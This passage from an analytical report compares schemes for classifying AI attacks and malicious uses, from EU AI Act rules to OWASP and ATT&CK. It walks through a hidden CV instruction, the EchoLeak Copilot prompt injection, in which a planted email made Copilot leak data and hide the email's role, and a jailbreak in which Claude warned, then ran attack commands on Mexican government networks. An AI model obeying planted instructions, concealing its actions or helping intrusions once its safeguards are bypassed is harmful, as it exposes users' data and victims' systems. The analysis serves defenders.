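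The commentary criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and attacks by insiders. The Act is somewhat wider, because it deals with accidental errors in a separate paragraph. It is less clear whether the Act covers insiders. An employee who poisons the training data is not obviously a "third party", although what they do fits the listed term "data poisoning". The European draft adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from an earlier version of the international standard.

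In December 2020, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a much broader classification in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*. The report sorted the assets to be protected into six groups, including data, models, people and processes, and sorted threats into eight: deliberate abuse, eavesdropping, physical attacks, accidental damage, malfunctions, outages, disasters and legal problems. The scheme covered flooded data centres as well as poisoned models, but it put most of the attacks discussed in this field under deliberate abuse.

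A year later, in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, ENISA narrowed its scheme to six main threats to machine learning: evasion, poisoning, "oracle" attacks that learn about a model by querying it, disclosure of models or data, compromised components, and malfunction. In 2023 ENISA addressed defences in its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, which ETSI lists among its references. The framework separates general security, AI-specific security and the needs of particular industries. ENISA's annual threat reports have since also covered criminals' use of AI.

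| Document | Position in December 2026 | Sorts mainly by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Five named threats |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | The Act's five threats, then type of defence |
| EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Phase of the life cycle |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Attack |
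| ENISA's 2020 taxonomy | Historical | Cause of harm, including accidents |

### A hidden instruction in a job application

Suppose the hiring tool uses a language model to read CVs and score them. An applicant adds a line in white text on a white background that tells the model to rate this candidate as the best match. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model reads the hidden line and gives a top score. This is an indirect prompt injection against a system that will be high-risk under the Act.

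The general duty fairly clearly covers this attack. The applicant is a third party who has altered the tool's output by exploiting its inability to separate instructions from the material it is scoring. The employer's invitation to submit a CV doesn't give the applicant permission to manipulate the score.

Finding the right term in the list is harder. The Act's wording of data poisoning does not fit, because the applicant never touched the training data. The draft standard's wider definition might fit, since it includes data used while the system is running. That would be odd, though, because the draft also gives "causative attack" as a synonym for data poisoning. In the 2006 scheme by Barreno and colleagues, that term meant an attack that changes training, and the hidden line changes nothing the model has learned.

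The best match is the Act's phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The CV is an input, and the applicant designed it to produce a wrong score. The score is plainly wrong when judged by the tool's purpose, which is to assess applicants, even though a provider might object that the model made no mistake because it followed an instruction as its developer had trained it to.

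A provider could also point to the words in brackets after that phrase, "adversarial examples or model evasion". The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, like the noise added to the panda photograph, and a whole hidden sentence is hard to describe that way. But the draft defines model evasion much more broadly, as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, so the hidden sentence qualifies.

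If the line instead told the model to reveal other applicants' details, the attack would also be a confidentiality attack. "Model flaws" could serve as a fallback, because failing to separate instructions from data is a design weakness, but that reading would make the term so broad that the other four would hardly be needed.

So the Act probably covers the attack, most naturally as model evasion. No court has been able to test this reading, because the duty does not yet apply. The general duty would cover the attack even if the list did not, since the list only states what protective measures must "include".

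The choice of term still matters because it determines which part of the standard a provider uses. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, but it covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page, without the five-part breakdown it gives the named threats. Its chapter on testing has headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality, but none for prompt injection. A provider that treated the hidden line as an adversarial example might test the tool with misspellings and small layout changes, and the tool could pass every test but still obey a hidden instruction from the next applicant.

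Classification is easier under the other standards. ISO/IEC 27090 lists prompt injection by name, and ETSI's broad definition of an adversarial attack covers any specially crafted input that causes unintended outcomes. ETSI also requires inputs to be checked and sanitised, which here could mean passing the model only the text a human reader would see.

### Open wording or a closed list?

The list's history supports open wording. In 2021, the Commission's original proposal named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators later added model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, while they were still negotiating, but they never added it to the list. If the list had been closed, a prompt injection such as the applicant's hidden line might have fallen outside the law even before it took effect, and covering it would have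 required another amendment.

The words "where appropriate" also let providers spend less effort on threats that barely apply to them. A provider that trains a model once, on records it created and controls, has less reason to worry about poisoning than one that retrains every week on material from the internet. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the wording. If the list were closed and had no such qualification, both providers would have to do the same work, and attackers would know which methods companies had no legal duty to consider.

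The argument for a closed list is that a company facing a large fine ought to be able to find out in advance what the law requires. Under the present wording, a provider may decide that protection against membership inference isn't appropriate for its product, and learn only after a leak that the regulator disagrees. Regulators in different member states may also disagree with each other. A fixed list would be easier to check, and a small company without security specialists could at least use it to plan its spending.

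But a list of names would still leave much room for dispute, as the hidden line shows for "adversarial examples", a name already on the list. Precise definitions and tests would settle more cases than extra names, and a standard can supply both without new legislation.

Open wording in the Act is therefore the better choice, but it gives the people who write the standard a lot of influence. Their work is also harder for outsiders to follow than lawmaking is. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft standard, while the Act is free to read. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

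## Classifying malicious uses of AI

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require the maker of a hiring tool to defend it against a CV with a hidden instruction, but it doesn't cover an applicant who gets an ordinary chatbot to write fake references. In that case, the chatbot works as designed, and the victim is an employer who may never have used it. "Evasion", "poisoning" and most other names for attacks on models describe a fault in an AI system, so they don't fit this fraud. If the applicant had to jailbreak the chatbot, NIST's "misuse violations" would cover the jailbreak but not the fraud.

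Schemes for malicious use therefore sort by other things. The table compares four of them.

| Sorted by | Example of a category | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of harm | Political security | Governments deciding which department should act |
| Tactic | Impersonation | Online services writing rules for users |
| Step of a cyberattack that AI assists | Researching a target | Analysts defending a network |
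| AI's share of the work | AI issues most of the commands | Anyone estimating how fast an attack could move |

### Forecasts and early categories

Classifying malicious uses by domain of harm goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It covers three domains: digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as surveillance and targeted propaganda). Few real cases existed at the time, and *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) groups the 2018 paper with studies that used foresight and hypothetical scenarios to map future risks.

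The domains are easy to explain and have room for harms that nobody has seen yet, but they are coarse. An AI-assisted break-in at a water company falls under digital security, and also under physical security if it stops a pump. The digital domain also includes attacks on AI systems themselves, such as poisoning, which later schemes try to separate from malicious uses of AI.

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI took up a narrower question: which parts of a cyberattack do language models assist? They published nine categories alongside an account of five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, whose OpenAI accounts they had closed. In plain words, the nine are:

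- researching targets
- writing scripts
- developing software tools
- tricking people (social engineering)
- looking for vulnerabilities
- preparing malicious code for delivery
- avoiding systems that detect unusual activity
- getting around security features
- obtaining resources for an operation

Microsoft matched these categories to MITRE's catalogues. The list drew on possible misuse as well as misuse the companies had observed, so a category's presence doesn't prove that anyone had used it. Some categories overlap. For example, code written to evade a detector could count as tool development, malicious code or avoiding detection. Because the list covers only cyber operations, it has no category for propaganda or fake sexual images.

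### What 191 reported cases contained

Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, tried to base their categories on a wider range of real events. They began with the research literature, then collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a manual keyword search and a tool that monitors millions of online sources. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 191 cases remained. Two researchers independently identified the tactics in each report and settled disagreements by discussion. The team revised the categories during this process, so the good fit between categories and cases is partly a result of the method. Applying the finished categories to new cases would be a fairer test.

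Their "misuse" is broader than malicious use as most security specialists understand it, because it includes attacks on AI systems. The taxonomy has ten tactics that exploit what a model can do and nine that compromise the model itself. (The text counts eight of the latter, but the table lists nine.)

Five of the ten categories exploit a human likeness. Marchal and colleagues distinguish them by whether the person shown is real, whether the depiction acts in real time, and what the content is for. A robocall in the voice of President Biden is "impersonation". A photograph of detained Indian wrestlers, altered to show them smiling, is "appropriated likeness", because it shows real people but does not act on their behalf. An invented person with a social media account is "sockpuppeting". Sexual images of adults without their consent and sexual images of children each have their own category,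 however the offender made them, because online services generally ban both regardless of how people use them.

The other five tactics are falsifying evidence, infringing intellectual property, counterfeiting, producing or spreading material at scale, and tailoring it to particular targets. One case can involve several of these. Marchal and colleagues also recorded each actor's apparent goal, though they admit this was sometimes an educated guess.

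| Apparent goal | Times a tactic served it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from content or services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |
| All others, including unclear | 31 | 12.4% |

These percentages are shares of 249, the sum of the counts, although Marchal and colleagues describe them as shares of reported cases. A case in which someone used three tactics to manipulate opinion therefore counts three times. Opinion manipulation may still be the most common goal, but the table doesn't give its share of the 191 cases.

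The main result, that nearly nine in ten of the recorded tactics exploited a model's ordinary capabilities, is less sensitive to this problem. Almost all the attacks on models were research demonstrations, and the sample contained only two real ones: a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures for use in training, and a chatbot modified to remove its limits. In one of the costliest frauds, which a catalogue of attacks on models would not include, scammers used AI to imitate a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker sent them $25 million.

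Press reports are a poor guide to how often each tactic occurs, though, because a fake recording of a president is much more likely to make the news than a criminal asking a chatbot to repair malware. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that hidden operations and less visible harms may be missing. That could explain why only three of the 249 entries concern cyberattacks.

A tactic also doesn't show whether the user meant harm. In February 2024, two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for action on guns. Marchal and colleagues include such cases because they raise ethical problems, although some don't break the rules of the service that produced the recording. A company deciding whether to close an account would have to consider the user's purpose and whether those involved had consented, as well as the tactic.

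### Threat reports from the companies that run the models

AI companies can find cases that journalists never hear about, because they can examine their customers' accounts. By 2025, several were publishing regular threat reports, each classifying cases differently. OpenAI's June 2025 report groups cases by kind of operation, including cyber espionage, fake employment schemes, covert influence operations and scams. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, sorts government-backed users of its Gemini models by country and by the stage of an attack they sought help with. Anthropic has matched its cases to ATT&CK, as Microsoft did with the nine categories.

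Suppose a North Korean programmer uses AI to invent a CV and a profile picture, and gets a remote job at an American company. OpenAI would call this a fake employment scheme, Google would file it under North Korea, and Marchal and colleagues would probably call it sockpuppeting. All three labels can be correct at once, but because they differ, nobody could add the companies' totals together or tell whether two companies had counted the same programmer.

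Anthropic has published the most detailed count. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. They summarised what each account holder had done, extracted the attack steps and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version.

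Most of the 832 people used the model to prepare for attacks, with 574 (69%) using it to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a network.

Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but this isn't strong support for ATT&CK, because Anthropic had selected these accounts for having enough information to match their activity to ATT&CK. Users whose behaviour was hard to match were therefore less likely to be in the sample. The selection also leaves out fraud, propaganda and other malicious uses that don't fall under the company's cyber rules.

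Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the actor's threat profile (T), the model's contribution to the harm (M) and the observed or potential impact (I).

score = T + M + I

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. Someone might clearly intend harm and get a model to write working malware, but have no known victim. With invented points, adding could give 25 + 30 + 0 = 55, while multiplying the same numbers would give 0. Anthropic wants to catch such people before they find a victim, so adding makes sense. The result measures how worried the company should be, not whether an attack will succeed.

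The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues concede. A selected sample of banned accounts can't establish their other claim, that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing.

Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. This may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring. If that weight went into the score, these accounts would score higher whatever damage they did. A stronger test would compare the scores with harm measured by someone outside Anthropic.

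Even with perfect scoring, a company sees only part of an attack. It has the user's prompts, its model's answers and, for a coding agent, many of the commands the model issued. It usually doesn't know what the same person asked a competitor's model, and it can't see a downloaded model running on the attacker's own computer. It may never learn whether anyone used the malware. Four in five of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that figure covers only misuse of Anthropic's products and could be very different elsewhere.

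### How ATT&CK records attackers' use of AI

The organisation under attack sees the intrusion but not the attacker's prompts. ATT&CK has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, "Artificial Intelligence" (T1588.007). In it, MITRE warns that the target cannot see much of this activity and that preventive controls cannot easily stop it.

Evidence that attackers used AI can be weak. Investigators believe that a language model wrote LazyWiper, malware that destroys data, because its code contains nonsensical comments, which the attackers could have deleted. Evidence is stronger when the malware calls a model. APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, has used a program that queries a language model for commands to run on the victim's computer.

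Version 19 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, added the techniques "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. The second covers the use of AI to research possible victims. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives the example of Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used language models to find think tanks, government bodies and experts to target with fraudulent emails.

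The same release split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" (hiding) and "Defense Impairment" (disabling protections). Guru and colleagues had found the old tactic in 84.4% of their accounts, more than any other tactic, so Anthropic would have to reclassify those accounts before comparing them with later ones.

MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026, adding more techniques involving AI and a "campaign" entry for the intrusion into Mexican government systems. Campaign entries list everything an attacker did in a single operation, so they can include ordinary hacking as well as AI use.

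The technique numbers in a campaign entry can leave out much of AI's role in an attack. In 2025, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on organisations around the world. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them steps that human intruders also take, such as mapping a network or trying stolen passwords. Claude Code's role appears mainly in the notes beside each number, so an analyst who compared only the numbers would have trouble telling this operation from one that people had carried out by hand.

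Anthropic counted 30 techniques in the same campaign. The two counts were based on different versions of ATT&CK. MITRE's notes also cite only Anthropic's public report, whereas Anthropic had the accounts themselves. Either difference could explain the gap.

Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. They attribute the group's danger to the software it built around Claude Code, which let the agent carry out successive stages and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no numbered technique for this, and they want MITRE to add categories for it. The two techniques that SCYTHE names don't cover it, because they are about research and content.

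MITRE has good reason to be careful, because autonomy belongs to the operation as a whole. Defenders can often look for traces of a single technique, but a victim might be able to infer autonomy only from the speed of the commands. Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the existing techniques, which seems better than adding another entry to one column. A separate field could record how much the AI decided, while the technique numbers continued to describe what happened on the network.

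### The intrusion into Mexican government agencies

The Mexican case involved both an attacker's use of AI and an attack on a model's safeguards. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the intrusion while testing new ways to search for threats, according to VentureBeat. Gambit published its first findings in February 2026 and a technical report in April.

Accounts of the attack differ on the number of attackers and victims. Gambit's statement, reproduced in CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, describes a single operator who broke into nine government organisations. Live Science also reports nine agencies, but attributes the attack to a small group and dates it from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), an early account, reports at least ten agencies, including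 a financial institution. The tenth may be that institution, which Gambit could have counted separately.

The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities and tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the first figure probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that the attacker had pretended to be taking part in an authorised search for security flaws. When Claude reached an obstacle, the attacker turned to ChatGPT. Anthropic later banned the accounts involved, but its records could cover only the part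 of the operation that used Claude.

The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes how the attacker also got into the office computers of Monterrey's water utility and tried to reach the systems that control its equipment. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, by the water industry's threat-sharing body, WaterISAC, reports that the attacker had shown no expertise in such systems but identified a possible route to them within hours.

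The four ways of sorting produce these results:

| Sorted by | The Mexican case |
|---|---|
| Domain of harm | Digital, with a possible political element because the attacker took voter data, and an attempt that could have become physical |
| Tactic | Loosely, scaling up work, with a cyberattack as the goal |
| Step of a cyberattack | Several, including researching targets, preparing attacks and stealing data |
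| AI's share of the work | About 75% of remote commands |

Sorting by tactic works worst for uses of AI in hacking. The list by Marchal and colleagues divides deceptive images and voices into fine categories but barely distinguishes between hacking uses. The steps in ATT&CK are far more informative for hacking, though they would be useless for classifying a fake recording of a politician.

SC Media gives the 75% figure as Claude Code's share of the remote commands sent to government computers. VentureBeat reports that AI carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" in the 2025 espionage campaign. Because these percentages count different things, they do not establish that the espionage campaign was more autonomous. An AI can also send most of the commands without making the most important decision, for example if a person chooses the target and sends ten commands, and the AI then sends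 90, mostly repeating failed attempts.

According to MITRE's notes on the espionage campaign, a person reviewed and approved a summary of the data before the theft. An investigator would therefore learn more from a record of who chose the target, who decided the next step and who approved the theft than from a single percentage. Such a record would also help in cases where AI gives advice but issues no commands. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that attackers used a chat tool for troubleshooting during intrusions in April and June 2026. AI's share of the commands in those intrusions might be zero even if the attackers would have failed without its advice.

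Without agreed thresholds, informed people also describe autonomy differently. Guru and colleagues call the 2025 group's agent an "autonomous operator", while WaterISAC, writing about the Mexican utility, considers AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". They are describing different cases, but they may also be using different standards. A person who approves only the final theft has delegated a great deal, but whether the rest of the attack counts as autonomous depends on the threshold used.

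### Does "excessive agency" fit the crime?

OWASP put the case into a scheme made for a different purpose. Besides its Top 10 lists, the organisation publishes regular round-ups of recent incidents. It collects these from online sources and direct reports, includes research findings as well as real attacks, and matches them to vulnerabilities on its Top 10 (OWASP, 2025). The round-up that includes the Mexico case covers 1 January to 11 April 2026, and OWASP doesn't present it as exhaustive (OWASP, 2026).

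According to the news site Claw Times, OWASP classified the Mexican case as excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, both from the 2025 list for language models, and as tool misuse, from the list for agents.

Excessive agency, meaning that a model has more power than its job requires, is a poor description of the attack on the Mexican agencies. The same round-up includes a clear example of excessive agency, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox. The agent's owner could have prevented the damage by limiting what it could do in the inbox. The Mexican agencies could not limit Claude Code in this way, because the attacker controlled it. Claude Code also had no more access than its job required, since that job was to break into government computers.

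The best argument for the label concerns Anthropic rather than the victims. A company selling a coding agent to strangers arguably should not let it run thousands of commands on other people's networks without stronger checks. This criticism is reasonable, and limits on autonomy might have slowed the attacker. But the same autonomy is useful to people testing their own networks. The commands were harmful because the attacker lacked permission, and Claude could not verify whether the attacker had it. The problem therefore lay at least as much in the company's safeguards against dishonest users as in the agent's powers.

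The other two headings fit only slightly better. Private data reached someone who should not have had it, but it came from government systems rather than a language model. The agent used tools harmfully, as the tool misuse entry requires, but for the person in charge of it. Prompt injection, which OWASP defines broadly enough to include jailbreaks, is the entry that best fits the attack on Claude's safeguards, but Claw Times does not list it among the three.

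Mislabelling incidents can lead to the wrong priorities. If OWASP counted many crimes like this one as excessive agency, the category would rise in its incident record, and developers might respond by cutting their own assistants' permissions. That could be sensible for other reasons, but it would not protect a tax office from a criminal with a Claude account. The tax office would need conventional defences, as did the device owners in the February 2026 campaign that GAO described.

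OWASP's round-up for the second quarter of 2025 raises the same difficulty. It includes a scam that used a cloned voice against banks and, like the Mexican case, didn't obviously need a flaw in an AI application. OWASP describes the 2025 round-ups as covering exploits "involving or targeting" generative AI, but its Top 10 labels don't distinguish between the two. The round-up for July to September 2026 still matches each entry to the two Top 10 lists. Adding a field with three values (AI as target, AI as tool, or both) would solve most of the problem. The Mexican case would be labelled "both", with prompt injection recorded for the attack on Claude's safeguards and ATT&CK techniques for the intrusion.

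## One attack under several schemes: the 2025 EchoLeak flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could have made Copilot leak confidential data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack exploited weaknesses in the language model and the ordinary web software around it, so nearly every scheme has a category for some part of the attack.

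### What Aim Labs found

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June.

The attacker's email looked like an ordinary business request, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material and followed the email's instructions, which included not mentioning the email. Copilot put the confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The recipient's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker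 through a Microsoft service that Copilot's security settings allowed.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak in a real attack. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that no bad actors had reached sensitive user data. That statement rests largely on what Microsoft could see, and the attack left the victim almost no sign of a leak. On the available evidence, EchoLeak was a vulnerability rather than an incident, but OWASP's incident record may still count it because the record draws on vulnerability databases.

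Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a link and the user clicks it.

### The attack, step by step

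Reddy and Gujral label each step of the attack with OWASP's 2023 list for language models. The table below merges two of their six steps, converts their labels to the 2026 list and adds the closest entries from other schemes. Most of the NIST and ATLAS entries come from Kiribuchi and colleagues, whose tables match their own categories to both schemes. "RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up material and adds it to the model's prompt.

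| Step | NIST (2025) | ATLAS | OWASP, language models (2026) | OWASP, agents | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends disguised instructions | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | LLM Prompt Injection | 1, prompt injection | ASI01, goal hijack | – |
| Copilot looks up the email | – | RAG Poisoning | 3, excessive agency, or 9, vector and embedding weaknesses | – | – |
| Copilot puts confidential data into an image address | Leaking information from user interactions (.036) or compromising connected resources (.039) | LLM Data Leakage | 2, sensitive information disclosure | – | – |
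| The user's software loads the image and sends the data out | – | The tactic Exfiltration | 10, improper output handling | – | – |
| The answer leaves out the email's role | – | The tactic Defense Evasion | 7, misinformation | – | – |
| The flaw as a whole | Privacy compromise | – | – | – | CWE-74, injection |

Some of these labels depend on the edition of the OWASP list. Reddy and Gujral put the second step under excessive agency because Copilot had more access to outside material than it needed. The 2026 list has an entry, missing from the 2023 list, for flaws in how an application looks things up. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* mentions the poisoning of retrieval results among the dangers, which fits this step at least as well as excessive agency does. The numbering has also changed, so "LLM06", one of Reddy and Gujral's labels for the step that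 sends the data out, now refers to unbounded consumption, which is unrelated to EchoLeak.

The schemes also produce different numbers of labels because they count different things. CVE counts flaws that a developer can fix separately, so EchoLeak has one number. CWE classifies the weaknesses behind a flaw. A CVE record can list several, but Microsoft listed one for EchoLeak. NIST classifies attacks by method and goal, ATLAS classifies steps, and OWASP's lists cover risks to an application, several of which can arise in one attack. The number of steps also depends on how one divides the attack, and Reddy and Gujral divide EchoLeak into four steps in their text, five in a diagram and six in their table.

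### What a defender can learn from each label

NIST's term "indirect prompt injection" describes only how the attack got in. A defender who had only that label would probably work on filtering emails and might never look at the automatic image loading that let the data out. ATLAS has technique names for both the entry and the data theft, so a defender can look for the step that is easiest to block. A customer still needs the CVE number to find out which product was at fault and whether it has been fixed.

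The OWASP labels are the most useful for a developer building a similar assistant, although the ranking could mislead them. Improper output handling is last on the 2026 list, but according to Invicti, OWASP extended that entry to cover software that automatically fetches outside content named in a model's answer. EchoLeak got the data out through such a fetch. If the fetch had been blocked, the attack would have needed a user to click. Blocking the fetch is easier than making a model ignore every planted instruction, which no one yet knows how to do.

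OWASP's agent list adds little here. Copilot could read emails and files but could not send an email by itself, so by OWASP's tests it was closer to a component than to an actor. The label "goal hijack" is accurate, but it suggests an agent taking action, whereas Copilot only wrote an answer.

CWE-74 covers software that passes untrusted input to another component without making it harmless to that component. A developer can learn from the label that Copilot mixed data with commands, but not that the receiving component was a language model, for which the usual remedies don't work.

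Reddy and Gujral also match each step to controls in NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Two of them, restricting the flow of information and protecting a system's boundary, appear in three of the six steps. Knowing this may be more useful to someone with a limited budget than any of the attack labels.

### A CVE record for a flaw with no faulty line

Organisations authorised to issue CVE numbers, such as Microsoft for its own products, reserve a number when they learn of a flaw and publish a record when they disclose it. According to the copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. The record contains the product's name, a one-sentence description of the flaw, a weakness type and a severity score. Other bodies then add their own assessments. CISA, the US cybersecurity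 agency, recorded "none" for exploitation three days after publication.

This system was designed for software that customers install. An administrator compares the installed version number with the record and applies the patch if it is missing. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the record has a dash in place of a version and a tag reading "exclusively hosted service". Tools that rely on CVE numbers can give odd results for such services. On 16 November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed the flaw, GCVE's page showed an automated forecast of about a 7% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities.

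Finding the fault is harder still. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and programmers can keep the database from running them by sending it commands and data separately. Reddy and Gujral point out that commands and data can't be separated so strictly in natural language. Copilot followed the email because language models follow instructions in text, not because of any line of code.

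Microsoft therefore made its repairs in the system around the model. They reportedly included removing certain links and images from incoming messages and letting customers restrict Copilot's use of outside emails. The restriction makes Copilot less useful, since outside emails often contain facts that people need. The repairs closed this route, but someone may find another way to exploit the same behaviour. Willison describes the general danger as a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. CVE numbers are assigned to flaws in particular products that have this combination, not to the combination itself.

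CWE records shared patterns, and MITRE, which maintains it, has added entries for AI. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that can't handle adversarial inputs, which is roughly evasion. In 2024, MITRE added CWE-1426, for failing to check a generative model's output, and CWE-1427, for failing to neutralise input used to prompt a language model. Microsoft classified EchoLeak under CWE-74, a broad parent category that also includes SQL injection, although CWE-1427 describes the flaw much better. A search for CWE-1427 would therefore miss one of the best-known prompt injection flaws. The word "neutralise" in CWE-1427 is also misleading, because it implies that a developer can make the input harmless, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for prompt injection.

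### Two severity scores for one flaw

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5 ("high"). Both used version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard scoring system, and agreed that the attack was easy to carry out and exposed a lot of confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the attacker could alter some data and that the flaw harmed components under separate control, which CVSS calls a change in "scope". The NVD disagreed on both points. In the sums below, 3.9 measures how easy the attack is, and the number after it measures the impact.

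NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Changing only the NVD's answer on scope would raise its score to 8.6, so scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores. Scope has no obvious answer for an AI assistant. Copilot can read whatever its user can read, so analysts may disagree about whether the assistant and the mailbox are one system or two. For an organisation that deals with critical flaws before high ones, the priority of this flaw would depend on which score it used.

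When Microsoft staff called for a register of AI vulnerabilities in 2020, they admitted that nobody knew how to score them. OWASP is now developing a severity score for this purpose, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP*, an online profile of the organisation, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 and describes AIVSS as the first AI-specific system to extend CVSS 4.0. EchoLeak illustrates that a better score would need to consider factors such as how much the assistant can read at a particular company and whether the same email works every time. But scorers can disagree about each added factor, and two experienced organisations have already given scores 1.8 points apart because they differed on two questions.

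In August 2026, NIST asked for views on modernising the NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the system around CVE. The workload is heavy. GCVE's quality scorecard for Microsoft alone covers 4,921 records from 180 days, or about 27 a day. Faster processing would help, but it would not settle what to write in the record of a flaw like EchoLeak.

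### Crosswalks between the schemes

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one scheme to those of another. In principle, an analyst can label an attack once and look up its labels in the other schemes. OWASP's 2026 list for language models has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, replacing the links scattered through the 2025 edition. Invicti lists the nine as ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE, two NIST documents on managing risk, a set of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, and three of OWASP's own products, including AIVSS. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is not among them, so an analyst can't use the appendix to match OWASP's "prompt injection" to NISTAML.015.

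OWASP tied each mapping to a particular version of the other framework. This is sensible because the schemes change often, but it also means the appendix becomes outdated as new versions come out.

The matches also differ in meaning. OWASP's prompt injection and ATLAS's are roughly the same attack, whereas a match between prompt injection and a security control means only that the control might help. FINOS's *Gen AI*, a catalogue of controls from an open-source group in the financial industry, calls its mapping to one set of detection rules "one-way and lossy" because the rules are related to the controls but not equivalent to them. CyberSaint, by contrast, writes that both OWASP lists map "cleanly" into obligations under the EU AI Act. The hidden instruction in the CV suggests otherwise, because it is a prompt injection, which has no obvious place among the five threats the Act names.

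OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is a larger, separate project that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. That makes 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework, and a new edition of any framework requires rechecking 51 of them.

Chaining two crosswalks loses more information than using one. Kiribuchi and colleagues match ATLAS's "LLM Jailbreak" to their own category of prompt injection, and match that category to six NIST entries. Software that followed both matches could relabel a user's jailbreak as "compromising connected resources", which NIST lists as a privacy attack. Each match is reasonable for someone reading the guide, but a program needs details of the attack to select the right one of the six entries.

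### Cisco's attempt at a single scheme

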